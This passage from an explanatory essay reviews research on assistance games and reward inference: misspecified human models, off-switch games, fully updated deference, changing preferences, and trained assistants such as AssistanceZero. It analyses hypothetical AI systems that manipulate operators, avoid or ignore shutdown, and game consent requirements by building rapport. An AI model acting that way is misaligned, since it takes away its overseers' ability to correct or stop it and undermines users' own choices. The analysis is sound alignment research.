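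But people make many such judgements, and they conflict. A complete recording of Alice's walk would show her judging the café better when she set out and the doughnut better at the door. It would also show her brain dividing the value of a meal by one plus the number of minutes until she gets it. But we couldn't tell from the recording whether this division is a flaw in her planning or part of what she values. The same brain process may also produce both biases and values. Armstrong notes that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust, so a machine that removed disgust as a bias might remove a moral value with it. Steven Byrnes asked him whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a further rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

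*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and challenges the assumption that people maximise a reward function, even approximately. If they don't, there may be no true pair for a brain recording to reveal.

The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. By Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, a machine overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves that function badly. When a machine gives someone heroin and they then ask for more, it has overridden their reward function if that function is the one they had before, but not if it includes a wish for heroin once they have taken it. The definition also has no natural zero point, because leaving someone with their ordinary weaknesses counts as overriding their reward function if they would serve it better without them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that if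 people are irrational, the machine that serves their preferences best will take decisions away from them.

Evidence about mechanisms therefore reduces the number of assumptions a machine needs and makes the remaining ones easier to examine. Few people would object to a machine that corrected a typing error or told Mara that the café was closed. Alice's case is different because the machine would have to decide whether her judgement at the start of the walk or at the door should count. It could ask her, but her answer might depend on where along the walk it asked.

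## What a wrong model of people costs

The human model includes assumptions that separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make, and designers will get some of these assumptions wrong. Researchers call this misspecification, meaning that the hypotheses the machine considers leave out the truth or describe it wrongly. The harm depends on whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward, and on whether the machine can detect the error.

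### How errors in the model affect the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how far the inferred θ can be from the true one when the learner assumes a wrong model of the person. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the behavior it predicts and the person's actual behavior. This divergence is zero when both give every action the same probability, and it grows as they differ more.

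In the worst case, the learner's estimate of θ can be far off even when its model of the person is almost right. If people choose from a continuous range of actions, then for any observed data and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that divergence, but for whom the squared error in the estimate of θ is more than half of the largest possible.

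We can picture Hong and colleagues' example as a person setting a dial between 0 and 1, where someone with a high θ wants a high setting. The learner assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, but a person whose θ is almost 0 actually favours a tiny band at the top of the dial a billion times more strongly than the model predicts. If the band is narrow enough, they still choose from it less than once in a thousand tries, so the model predicts nearly all their behaviour correctly. But a learner that sees a single choice from that band will infer that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias would have to affect exactly the actions that the learner sees.

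They also prove a more reassuring result, which assumes that the data determine a unique best θ and that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ. Roughly, this means that an action that has become less attractive as θ increases can't become more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Under these conditions,

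E[(inferred θ − true θ)²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL divergence]

where c measures how strongly concave the logarithm is, and the divergence is averaged over the situations the person encounters. A better human model therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error. But the bound applies to the squared error, so with c = 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the typical error can still be about 0.14. Making it ten times smaller requires a divergence a hundred times smaller.

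Concavity can fail even in simple situations. In one 3 × 3 grid, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The paper also bounds the divergence for people with false beliefs about what their actions do. However, the bound multiplies the error in those beliefs by a large number, which is 75,000 in the paper's grids, where there are five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the likely size of the error.

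In those grids, a simulated person could cross dangerous ground to reach a distant goal or settle for a smaller reward nearby. The person underestimated the risk of slipping or undervalued later rewards, and the learner didn't know this. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the bias. It also did so in a game where the learner had to infer a landing pad's position from how simulated pilots flew towards it.

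Ten people then played a version of the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten, and gave the learner a series of human models that ranged from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position.

These results are encouraging, but each experiment estimated only a single number, and the true value was always among the candidates. Hong and colleagues also measure error in the inferred reward rather than the harm a machine would do by acting on it, because some environments greatly amplify small disagreements. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions don't hold could get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

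Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyse the most common human models, including the optimal and Boltzmann-rational ones, and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* compares a learner that knows how a person is irrational with one that always assumes Boltzmann-rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. A short-sighted person may walk to a poor reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A learner that assumes they considered both will infer that the nearby reward is almost as good.

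Some errors matter less. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learner that is wrong only about how random someone's choices are will infer the right reward multiplied by a constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The paper also proves that if a person is slightly mistaken about the goal, a reward learned from enough data works about as well in new environments as the person's own understanding of the goal would. But an error about randomness can still do harm if the machine also uses its mistaken estimate to decide how to help, as when the assistant hid the manual from someone it had misjudged.

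### Mistaking behaviour for teaching

In CIRL, the person has a reason to teach the machine, and a machine that expects this can learn more from each of the person's actions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies what happens if the person isn't teaching.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed, as walking on the pavement always is. A literal person, who is only trying to reach the goal, picks grass or pavement with equal probability if grass is allowed. A teacher always walks on the grass if it is allowed, to show the robot that it is. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees the person use the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/3 if the robot assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is a teacher.

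If the robot wrongly assumes that the person is acting literally, it learns too little, but further observations can correct this. If it wrongly assumes that the person is teaching, it may become certain of something false and then have no reason to ask for clarification.

Milli and Dragan prove that this second error is never less costly than the first in any game where both players share a reward. Let U(person, robot) be the reward they obtain together. A literal robot is one that assumes a literal person, and a teaching-aware robot is one that assumes a teacher. Then

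U(teacher, teaching-aware) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching-aware)

The first inequality holds because the teaching-aware robot is the best partner for a teacher. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

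The test on people used data from an earlier experiment with sixty participants recruited online. They moved through grids where reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Each point was worth two cents. Some participants just collected points. The others knew that another person would see their moves and then play a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as well as their own.

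As the theorem predicts, the teaching-aware robot did significantly worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with teachers. The teaching-aware robot had done better than the literal robot with simulated teachers, but surprisingly, it did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that people differ. The literal model better fit 89.7% of the participants who weren't asked to teach, but the teaching model better fit only 70.0% of those who were. When the researchers simulated teachers who followed the teaching model only 70% of the time, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The teaching-aware robot should still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real teachers must also have departed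 from the model in ways the researchers hadn't identified.

Milli and Dragan then gave the teaching-aware robot a model that mixed literal and teaching behaviour. This model predicted the teachers' moves much better, but the robot inferred the reward no more accurately. They prove that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring the reward. An example with drinks illustrates the proof. Three coffee lovers order two coffees and a water, and six tea lovers order four teas and two waters. A machine has to work out from the orders who likes what, starting from even odds for each person.

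| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee lovers order water | 1/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time |
| Tea lovers order water | 1/3 of the time | 2/3 of the time |
| Inference when someone orders water | 50% tea lover | 67% tea lover |
| Probability it gives to the true tastes of all nine | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly and gives the nine orders four times the probability that Model B does. But Model B is better at identifying people's tastes, because two of the three people who ordered water were tea lovers. The machine assumes that tea lovers and coffee lovers are equally common, when this group has twice as many tea lovers, and Model B's error about water happens to compensate for that mistake. Correcting one part of a model of people can therefore make inference worse if another part is still wrong.

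### A machine that manipulates because it trusts its model

A wrong human model can also lead a machine to manipulate people, even without rigging. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an operator who has one of three equally likely preferences. The machine can leave the operator alone and receive an accurate report of what they want, or manipulate them, which changes the report in a predictable way.

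Suppose the operator wants the machine to do job A, do job B or shut down. Doing the right job is worth 1, doing a job the operator doesn't want is worth −1, and shutting down is worth 0. Manipulating the operator saves a little time, which is worth 0.01. Two models describe how manipulation changes what the operator asks for. In the forward model, someone who wants A asks for B, someone who wants B asks for shutdown, and someone who wants shutdown asks for A. In the backward model, each request shifts the other way.

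| Machine's policy | Value if the forward model is true | Value if the backward model is true |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the operator alone and obey | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Manipulate, then undo a forward shift | 0.68 | −0.66 |
| Manipulate, then undo a backward shift | −0.66 | 0.68 |

A machine that is sure of either model will manipulate the operator, because it expects to learn what they want and save time. If the other model is true, the machine always does the wrong thing and would do better to shut down at once, which is worth 0. Leaving the operator alone and obeying works equally well under both models and loses at most 0.01.

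The machine manipulates because it thinks it can decode the result, not because it is trying to change θ or falsify its evidence. With these numbers, it manipulates only if it gives one model a probability above about 99%. At 90%, manipulating has an expected value of about 0.54, so the machine obeys. Its behavior therefore depends heavily on whether the designers include both models and keep it from becoming overconfident in one of them.

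### When an error removes the reason to defer

The off-switch game shows that a machine has reason to let people stop it if their decision tells it something about the value of its plan. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove this reason. In one case, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot can take a safe action or a risky one. In one robot out of ten, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign in the formula for the reward:

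| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky action (2 − 52θ) | 2 | −50 |
| Value according to the faulty robot (2 + 52θ) | 2 | 54 |
| Value of the safe action | 1 | 1 |

The person knows θ and advises the robot. Even if a faulty robot learns θ perfectly from this advice, it takes the risky action, because that action scores higher under its formula for either value of θ. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average result by 2.5. With the best possible advice, the average is still about −1.05.

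Giving the person an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The person can now recommend the safe action and press the switch if the robot ignores the advice. This strategy earns 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the switch works, it will, and the expected losses return. Designers could try to prevent this by rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is too large, a working robot will shut down too, and the person gains nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would have earned by continuing, the robot accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch would slightly lower its total reward, but avoids the switch when doing so would slightly raise it.

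These examples don't contradict the theorems about the off switch, which assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey objects that people want an off switch for the cases where something has gone wrong. An error in the prior over θ can have the same effect as the wrong sign.

The robot could try to check its own model. Smitha Milli and others proposed that a robot obey for a trial period while testing how well its model predicts the person's instructions, and keep obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still do harm. The person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software treats the two as the same action. The robot predicts this action correctly every time, concludes that its model is accurate, and begins to act on its own. Whenever it chooses this action, it takes the bad version. If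 the good action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown instructions permanently.

Deference can also fail without a programming error. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the person makes no mistakes, and that asking them carries no penalty. (A corrigible machine is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot can do two jobs. When it proposes the first, the person tells it to shut down, so it learns that this job is harmful. The second is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round. The robot stays on because shutting down is worth 0, whereas skipping this round and proposing the second job in the next has an expected value of 49.5 over the remaining 99 rounds.

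The person can prevent this if they can also answer "wait", because the robot then interprets "shut down" as meaning that neither job is worth doing. But the other two assumptions remain. People make more mistakes when they evaluate long plans, which gives the robot more reason to overrule them. The robot could ask about each small step instead, but a household robot that asks before picking up every mug would be useless. According to the post, a robot that doesn't shut down in these examples usually waits or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the person rejected.

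### Fully updated deference

The robot in the 100-round game stays on because it can still learn. Yudkowsky describes a more general version of this, the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain machine defers to people because they know something it doesn't. But it might do better to stay on, learn what they know, and act on that knowledge. Once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. If it foresees this, it also has a reason to resist being shut down now.

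*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Russell, gives the example of a machine that assumes people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so the machine rules out blue paperclips. Suppose the machine can achieve a value of 1 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues a wrong one, while people left to themselves would achieve 0.6. Learning which goal is right reduces the value achieved by 0.05.

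| Machine's choice | Expected value by the machine's own beliefs | Value if people want something else entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Guess between red paperclips and yellow staples | 0.5 | 0 |
| Let people shut it down | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stay on, find out which is right, then act | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The machine would shut down if its only other option were to guess what people want, but it stays on when it can learn. Staying on is a disaster if people want neither paperclips nor staples, because the machine gave every other goal zero probability.

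Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that this isn't a strong argument against their approach. If people want red paperclips or yellow staples, the machine is right to stay on, because it will serve them better than they could serve themselves. The harm occurs only when the prior leaves out the true reward function, and this misspecification would also cause harm with a machine that learned values in some other way.

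In the essay, Russell similarly objects that the machine would behave this way only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except the three kinds of office supplies. He adds that a slightly wrong prior could be good enough. If the machine's final goal still gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the machine. He also argues that people might object to the machine staying on to observe, so it should ask about that too unless observing is certain to be harmless.

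Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops gathering evidence once more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before the machine is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values by that point. If a rule did work, people could trust the resulting machine to act alone, but they still couldn't switch it off or correct it.

According to the essay, the main question is whether the machine can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's figure of 99.9% doesn't settle this, because it measures the error by its consequences. A reward function that differs only slightly from the true one could still lose people much more than 0.1% in environments like those Hong and colleagues mention, where small disagreements about the reward have large effects. The reply shows that uncertainty doesn't cause the failure.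 But on the reply's own account, uncertainty can't protect people from a prior that leaves out the truth, and many researchers want corrigibility as insurance against this kind of error.

### Does a richer model help?

Cause-modelling proposals are meant to avoid misspecification by considering more explanations for what people do. This can help. In Carey and Everitt's example, a machine that treats both models of the operator as plausible leaves the operator alone. But each added explanation also needs a probability, and a wrong probability can make the machine harder to correct.

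Suppose a machine is 99% sure that Mara prefers coffee to tea, but she keeps telling it that she prefers tea. A machine with a simple model of her assumes that what she says about her tastes is 90% reliable. A machine with a richer model also allows a 10% chance that she is embarrassed about drinking coffee, in which case she would say "tea" 90% of the time even if she preferred coffee.

| Times Mara says she prefers tea | Simple machine's probability that she prefers coffee | Richer machine's probability |
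|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 92% | 95% |
| 2 | 55% | 92% |
| 3 | 12% | 91% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 91% |

Once Mara has said three times that she prefers tea, the simple machine concludes that she does. The richer machine stays at least 90% confident that she prefers coffee, however often she repeats herself, because an embarrassed coffee drinker would say the same thing as a tea drinker. If Mara is embarrassed, the richer machine is right and the simple one gives her the wrong drink. If she isn't, the richer machine is wrong, and repeating herself will never correct it. The richer machine could learn more from other evidence, such as what she drinks when alone, but only if its model correctly describes how embarrassment affects that too.

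Inference improved in the landing experiment as the human model approached real behaviour, but this is limited evidence for richer models because Hong and colleagues moved the whole model towards the truth at once. Researchers who build causal models usually add one part at a time, and the drinks example shows that this can make inference worse along the way. They can also leave out a part they haven't thought of. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on uncertain and error-prone people assumed that their way of behaving stays fixed, which isn't true of someone who is still learning.

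*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aims to describe exactly which errors each standard human model can tolerate, and so how much misspecification researchers have to remove. In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one reader argued that human irrationality isn't a problem as long as the machine knows exactly how people are irrational. Another commenter agreed that misspecification was the more serious problem, but doubted that anyone could eliminate it without simulating whole minds. They preferred to look for learners that still work when their human model is wrong.

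Carey's suggestion for shutdown follows this second approach. A small, separate module would watch for shutdown commands and override everything else. Programmers could verify its code even if they had made mistakes in the prior, the reward or the list of actions. The rest of the machine would need a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to disable it.

Carey and Everitt later specified what a machine with a working off switch has to do. It must shut down when asked, ensure that people ask whenever carrying on would be worse for them than stopping, and avoid making itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do harm. They prove that any machine meeting all three conditions is at least as good for people, on average, as a neutral outcome worth 0. Designers can check the first condition without knowing what people value, but the other two are harder because whether carrying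 on is worse than stopping depends on the person's true reward function.

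## Whether there is a fixed preference to learn

Carey and Everitt's conditions for a safe off switch and the definition of reward hacking both refer to the person's true reward function. CIRL assumes that everyone has such a function, knows it from the start and never changes it. If preferences change, or form only when someone asks about them, even complete information about a person might not determine a single reward function for a machine to maximise.

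*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people's preferences depend on how options are described and can change after they choose. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the odds are identical. After a difficult choice, they often come to like the option they picked more and the other one less, especially if their first preference was weak. A machine that asks someone to choose may therefore help to create the preference it records. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations, whose values drift between generations and can shift abruptly when conditions change.

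A CIRL machine cannot represent a change of mind. Suppose it assumes that what people say about their wishes is 80% reliable, and someone refuses a certain kind of video ten times and then asks for it ten times. The answers cancel out, and the machine is as uncertain as it was at the start. Shah acknowledged this limit in a comment that Armstrong quotes in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020). Within one episode of the game, a person can't begin by not wanting heroin and later come to want it. If this happens in the real world, the game's optimal policy is no longer optimal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change between rounds, but not in response to the machine.

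### A model of changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model both kinds of change with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. At each step, the current situation s, the person's current θ and the machine's action a together determine the probabilities of what comes next:

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

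Here θ stands for the person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions that affect how they evaluate events. The machine influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the machine had done nothing. The same event can have different rewards under different values of θ, so an objective must specify which value of θ determines the reward at each step.

In the main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps him in his original state or returns him to it if he has changed. In his original state, Bob assigns a value of −100 to being shown the theories and 10 to being left alone. As a conspiracy theorist, he assigns 100 to being shown them and −100 to being left alone.

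Suppose the system counts each reward as Bob feels it at the time. Over H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, or 100H − 200 in total. Over two steps, leaving him alone wins by 20 to 0. Over three, influencing him wins:

| Policy over three steps | Scored as Bob feels at each step | Scored by his original view | Scored by his altered view |
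|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy theories | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Always show them | 100 | −300 | 300 |

The system influences Bob whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues assume that it knows all of Bob's possible reward functions and how its actions change them, so it hasn't falsified any evidence or misread him, and a better method of inferring rewards wouldn't help. They also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be before, a system with a long enough horizon that counts reward as the person feels it will cause the change.

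Shortening the system's planning horizon prevents this but can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gives a user more reward now but makes them distrust later recommendations, so a system that considers only the next step will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

### Eight objectives

Another option is to serve the preferences the person had at the start. According to Kanwal and Tran, inverse reinforcement learning comes closest to this of the standard methods, because it relies on preferences people revealed in early demonstrations. If Bob starts in his original state, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns his preferences, it keeps showing him the theories, and if he loses interest, it draws him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the system later may not help, because by then Bob will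 say he wants to stay as he is.

Serving initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and now values every further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

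Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob if the horizon exceeds two steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in bad preferences; makes Derek a miserable poet |
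| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't improve on that course; still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Chooses clickbait; can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One state that designers consider correct | Designers must know which state that is |
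| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have, so the policy cannot harm any version of the person by that version's own standard. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other can improve on for one reward function without doing worse by another. In Bob's case, showing him even one conspiracy theory is worse than inaction by his original view, so only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real cases too.

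Carroll and colleagues argue that making θ part of the state, so that a single reward function covers all of Bob's moods and opinions, only hides the choice of objective. If the function scores each step by Bob's θ at that step, it is the real-time objective again, and someone would have to choose any other way of scoring.

They doubt that any definition of optimal behaviour will be satisfactory when preferences change, but they don't conclude that helpful assistants are impossible. People help friends whose preferences change, usually in ways that both find acceptable, without a theory of whose evaluation counts.

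### Strawberries and heroin

People object to some changes in their preferences but not to others. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick when about to eat strawberries and says, correctly, that they wouldn't enjoy them. An AI knows that strawberries would become their favourite food after a few tries, and talks them into it. This seems fine, but it wouldn't seem fine if the AI talked them into trying heroin. A ban on all preference changes would also be unacceptable, since it would stop people from learning anything about their own tastes.

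Suppose that strawberries and heroin are each worth −5 the first time a person tries them and 5 each time after that, that going without is worth 0, and that the person would never try either without the AI. The real-time objective favors introducing both if the horizon is longer than two steps, and the final-reward objective always does. The initial-reward, natural-shifts and ParetoUD objectives rule out both. None of the five objectives can distinguish the two cases, because the numbers are the same. In practice, heroin's effects on health would make the numbers differ, but many people would also object to an AI that forced a harmless drug on someone.

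Carroll and colleagues make the same point with another example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her every time, even when she is tired. The mathematics and the numbers are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. Others would call the nudge paternalistic.

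A model of what causes preferences can include information that these numbers omit. Armstrong describes someone who orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it and comes back for more. This is evidence that they like it, unless they owe money to the mobster who cooks it. A causal model is enough in this case because it can attribute the praise to fear.

Heroin is a harder case because the person really does want it later. The model can trace that desire to the drug's effect on the brain, and a desire for strawberries to repeated tasting. It can also predict how the person would have felt without the drug or the tasting. But it needs a further rule to decide which of these causes disqualifies a preference. Yudkowsky's idea of an extraneous cause, such as a slip of the finger, doesn't supply that rule, because repeated tasting isn't a reason to like strawberries either, yet we accept the preference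 it produces.

Armstrong doubts that the obvious rule, permitting persuasion and forbidding force, would work for a very powerful AI, because for such an AI the two might be almost the same. If it can predict which argument will succeed with a given person, presenting that argument changes their preferences as reliably as force would. He concludes that designers have to build in their own judgements about what separates persuasion from force.

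Kanwal and Tran propose to state such judgements as limits on how a system may change people. They divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. One limit concerns conflict between the layers:

Σ γᵗ · D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

D measures how strongly the layers disagree at time t about what to do, γ discounts later conflict, and ε is the amount of conflict that designers will tolerate. This limit could separate a craving for heroin from a liking for strawberries, since only the craving usually conflicts with a person's longer-term commitments. A second limit requires that the person, looking back at the end, doesn't regret what happened.

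Bob's conversion could pass both tests if he adopts the conspiracy theories wholeheartedly, because his layers would then agree and he would regret nothing. Excluding his case requires a separate limit on manipulation, which Kanwal and Tran also call for, and someone then has to define manipulation. Designers could use a causal model to check whether a system had broken such a limit, but not to decide where to set it.

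A list of illegitimate causes can also go out of date. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes an assistant designed to act only with its users' consent. As it becomes part of their lives, it builds emotional rapport with them because trusting users are easier to assist. They then approve actions they would otherwise have refused. Nobody has coerced them, and designers who defined consent as explicit approval would find nothing wrong. Most people would also call this reward hacking, since the assistant meets its requirement by making approval easier to get.

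### Whether a true reward function exists

Spizzirri questions whether a person has a definite reward function at each moment, which we have assumed so far. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the utility function that assistance games try to estimate doesn't exist. Spizzirri grants that a machine that is uncertain about people's values and defers to correction is a real improvement. But its uncertainty is only about which utility function a person has, so it can't represent the possibility that they have none.

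*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not consider the two equally good. We can test for this by adding $100 a year to one option. If the two had equal utility, the extra money would settle the choice. If the person is still undecided, no utility function describes their preferences.

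A CIRL machine that models humans as Boltzmann-rational would misinterpret this person. If they leaned towards each country equally often, it would infer that the two were worth about the same to them, and so that it would matter little which one it chose for them.

Berlin's view is influential, but it is a philosophical position that people can reject. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experimental support for the more modest claim that some preferences are incomplete. A machine could accommodate incomplete preferences by keeping several scores instead of one. Spizzirri answers that the machine must still choose one action, so it has to weigh the scores against each other, pick arbitrarily or ask the person. He thinks asking every time wouldn't scale. This objection is weaker for rare and important choices such as emigration, where most people would want an assistant to ask.

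In one sense, a fixed reward function always exists. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective for a person whose preferences change, they can rewrite it as a fixed reward function over complete histories. But the eight objectives produce different functions for Bob, and the proof gives no reason to prefer one of them. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a uniquely correct one exists. Even if it does, they see no practical way to find it, because a learner would have to correct perfectly for people's biases, or people would have to give feedback in an ideal state of mind that nobody can reach.

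This affects what counts as reward hacking. A system that converts Bob scores well on a measure of his satisfaction, but it has done him serious harm by his original view and served him well by his altered one. We can call this reward hacking only after deciding which view gives the true reward.

### Narrower goals and preferences about deliberation

One reply is that machines don't need to learn everything a person values. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post about CIRL, who had worked on IRL, said that IRL algorithms are meant to learn shorter-term, instrumental preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts this for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People can usually weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, and their tastes are unlikely to change much before the task is done. A single reward function may then be accurate enough, and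 a system confined to the task has little opportunity to change people's preferences.

The reply is less convincing for a general assistant that handles many such tasks. Suppose it can earn a reward of 0.9 for each essay it writes and 0.6 for each trip it plans. If it maximises the total, it has an incentive to persuade its user to ask for essays, even if each reward function is correct for its own task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving the assistant incomplete preferences of its own. It would rank outcomes that follow from the same sequence of requests but have no preference between outcomes that follow from different sequences, so it would have no reason to steer the user from one sequence to another. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to build this at scale.

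It also proposes that general assistants should instead aim to fill the role of a good assistant as society defines it. Such an assistant would leave hard choices to the user and let the user's values grow without manipulating them. This replaces the search for a true reward function with a public standard, but people still have to agree on which changes to a user's values the standard allows.

Another reply is that people have preferences about how to deliberate, even where they have no settled view about the outcome. In the same 2016 comments, Christiano attributed this position to Russell, though he said he might have misunderstood it, and found it very reasonable. On this view, a machine would learn what kind of moral deliberation people endorse and then carry it out, instead of directly inferring their views on, say, population ethics. The machine would also have a reason to treat strawberries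 and heroin differently, since someone who is happy to be talked into trying a new food may object to any change that a drug forces on them.

Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that people know how to find out what they value, and thought many are wrongly confident that they do. He expected AI to speed up moral philosophy later than most other work, because nobody understands well how people work out their values. Spizzirri objects that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, and people disagree about those too.

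A machine can also change how someone prefers to deliberate. After his conversion, Bob might think the best way to make up his mind is to watch more conspiracy videos. The designers would then have to decide whether his earlier or later standards of deliberation should count.

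## What trained systems show

Most of the examples so far are games small enough to solve by calculation. Experiments with trained systems can show whether the same failures arise when a machine has to learn how to behave, and which remedies help. Only a few of these systems play assistance games. The rest learn from human ratings, or from models that predict those ratings, so their failures are evidence about the problem CIRL addresses, not about CIRL itself.

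### Cooperative assistants

The assistant in *AssistanceZero* helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint, so the assistant has to infer it from the blocks that the person places and breaks. Each correct change to the building earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1. This game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

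A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. A change that makes training easier can therefore bring back an incentive for reward hacking. The method that worked keeps the shared reward. It uses a neural network to predict both the blueprint and the person's next actions, and searches ahead through possible moves.

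The assistant also needs a simulated person to train with. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player as the assistant, and compared eight human models. Three of them show the main differences:

| Human model | Error in predicting real players' actions (cross entropy) | House finished after 3 minutes | House finished after 10 minutes |
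|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.2 | 79% | 99% |
| Imitates the recorded players | 1.9 | 9% | 41% |
| Combines imitation with planning | 2.0 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

The assistants that trained with the Boltzmann-rational model, or with another model that assumed nearly optimal play, performed worst. Those that trained with a model combining imitation and planning generally performed best, even when they had to help a different simulated person. This supports the critics' view that the usual human model is poor. But the better models copy what people do without representing their beliefs or biases. The researchers had also given the players their blueprints, so they knew what every player wanted and didn't have to separate wants from mistakes.

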